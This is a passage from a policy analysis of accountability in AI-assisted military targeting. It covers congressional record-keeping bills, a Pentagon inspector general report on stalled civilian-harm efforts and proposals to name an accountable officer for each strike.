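The bills in Congress provide for parts of such a record. According to Just Security, senators proposed records of targeting decisions, audit mechanisms and a repository of system failures. But the bills include little detail on what a record must contain for someone to reconstruct a decision, and few require reports on civilian harm or on people's overreliance on software. A repository of software failures might not include the farmhouse case, because software that accurately repeats an outdated map has not failed in the technical sense.

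### The inspector general's findings

Records are useful only if someone investigates. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the department's 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions (DoD Office of Inspector General (2026)). By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had not fully met any of them when the plan's final phase ended in September 2025.

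Some of the causes were ordinary. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not choose the offices mainly responsible for each action until December 2024. But in February 2025, senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. The secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, yet parts of the department had already stopped funding a data platform for tracking civilian harm, ended the committee's meetings and lost or reassigned many of the specialists.

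The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree with the recommendation for a plan to ensure compliance, so it remained unresolved. Just Security goes further and concludes that the department is already violating the law. A former Pentagon official in charge of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that understated the cuts. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers accused the administration of impeding civilian protection, potentially in violation of federal law (The Intercept).

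The review was about civilian harm in general rather than AI, but the cuts affect both. Even a perfect log of the farmhouse decision would be little use if no one could find out who had been inside. The Intercept reports that the top commander in the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The inspector general's report, released the same day, described a platform that could have helped with this.

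### One accountable person for each engagement

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of US House members that can hold hearings but not pass bills, took up these questions on 16 September 2026 in its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or a software supplier. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

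One response is to make the person who approves a recommendation more clearly accountable for it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name a specific individual in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want people to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. Senator Adam Schiff's bill also calls for a designated commander, but for "each engagement or class of engagements".

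There is a strong case for naming an officer as responsible for each accepted recommendation. When a database office, a software company and several headquarters all contribute to a strike, each can assume that another has checked the target, as reportedly happened at Minab. An officer who will have to answer for the decision has a reason to ask for the missing check. Naming an officer would also make it harder for officers to blame the machine for advice they wrongly accepted.

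The objection to holding a named officer responsible is that the officer may have had no means of judging the recommendation. The ICRC observes that users may be willing to assess a complex system's output but unable to, because they cannot detect its errors or allow for its limits. If the operational headquarters has discarded the report about the family, naming the brigade commander identifies someone to punish but does not correct the cause. Fear of blame could also lead officers to reject good recommendations, and some of those rejections would lead to deaths.

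Schiff's bill adds a further risk because its phrase "class of engagements" might include all 1,000 strikes on the first day of a campaign. One commander could not review them all in a day, even at six minutes each. If one commander were named as accountable for the whole day, that person would not have reviewed most of the targets.

The proposal is therefore worth adopting only if the named officer also has the means to judge. At a minimum, that includes the relevant test results, access to the underlying sources, enough time for the check, and the right to refuse approval or refer the case upward without a penalty. The officer would answer for how well they used those means. Other people would answer for the parts they controlled:

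| What went wrong | Who should answer for it first |
|---|---|
| A database lists a school as a barracks | The officer in charge of the database |
| The army never tested the software in snow but issued it for winter use | The official who approved its use |
| The headquarters allowed two minutes for a six-minute check | The commander who set the pace |
| An earlier level dropped the safer plan and kept no record | The officer who approved that cut, and whoever bought software that keeps no record |
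| The commander had a scout's warning and ignored it | The commander |

More than one row can apply to the same strike. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack on Minab. If that reporting is right, the commanders and whoever left the bad database entry uncorrected are both responsible.

An army that requires a named officer to sign for each recommendation it accepts can test this rule in an exercise, before anyone is hurt. It can give the officer a recommendation with too little time or information to judge it, and see whether the officer refuses to sign. If officers sign anyway, or their superiors punish those who refuse, requiring a signature does not protect civilians.
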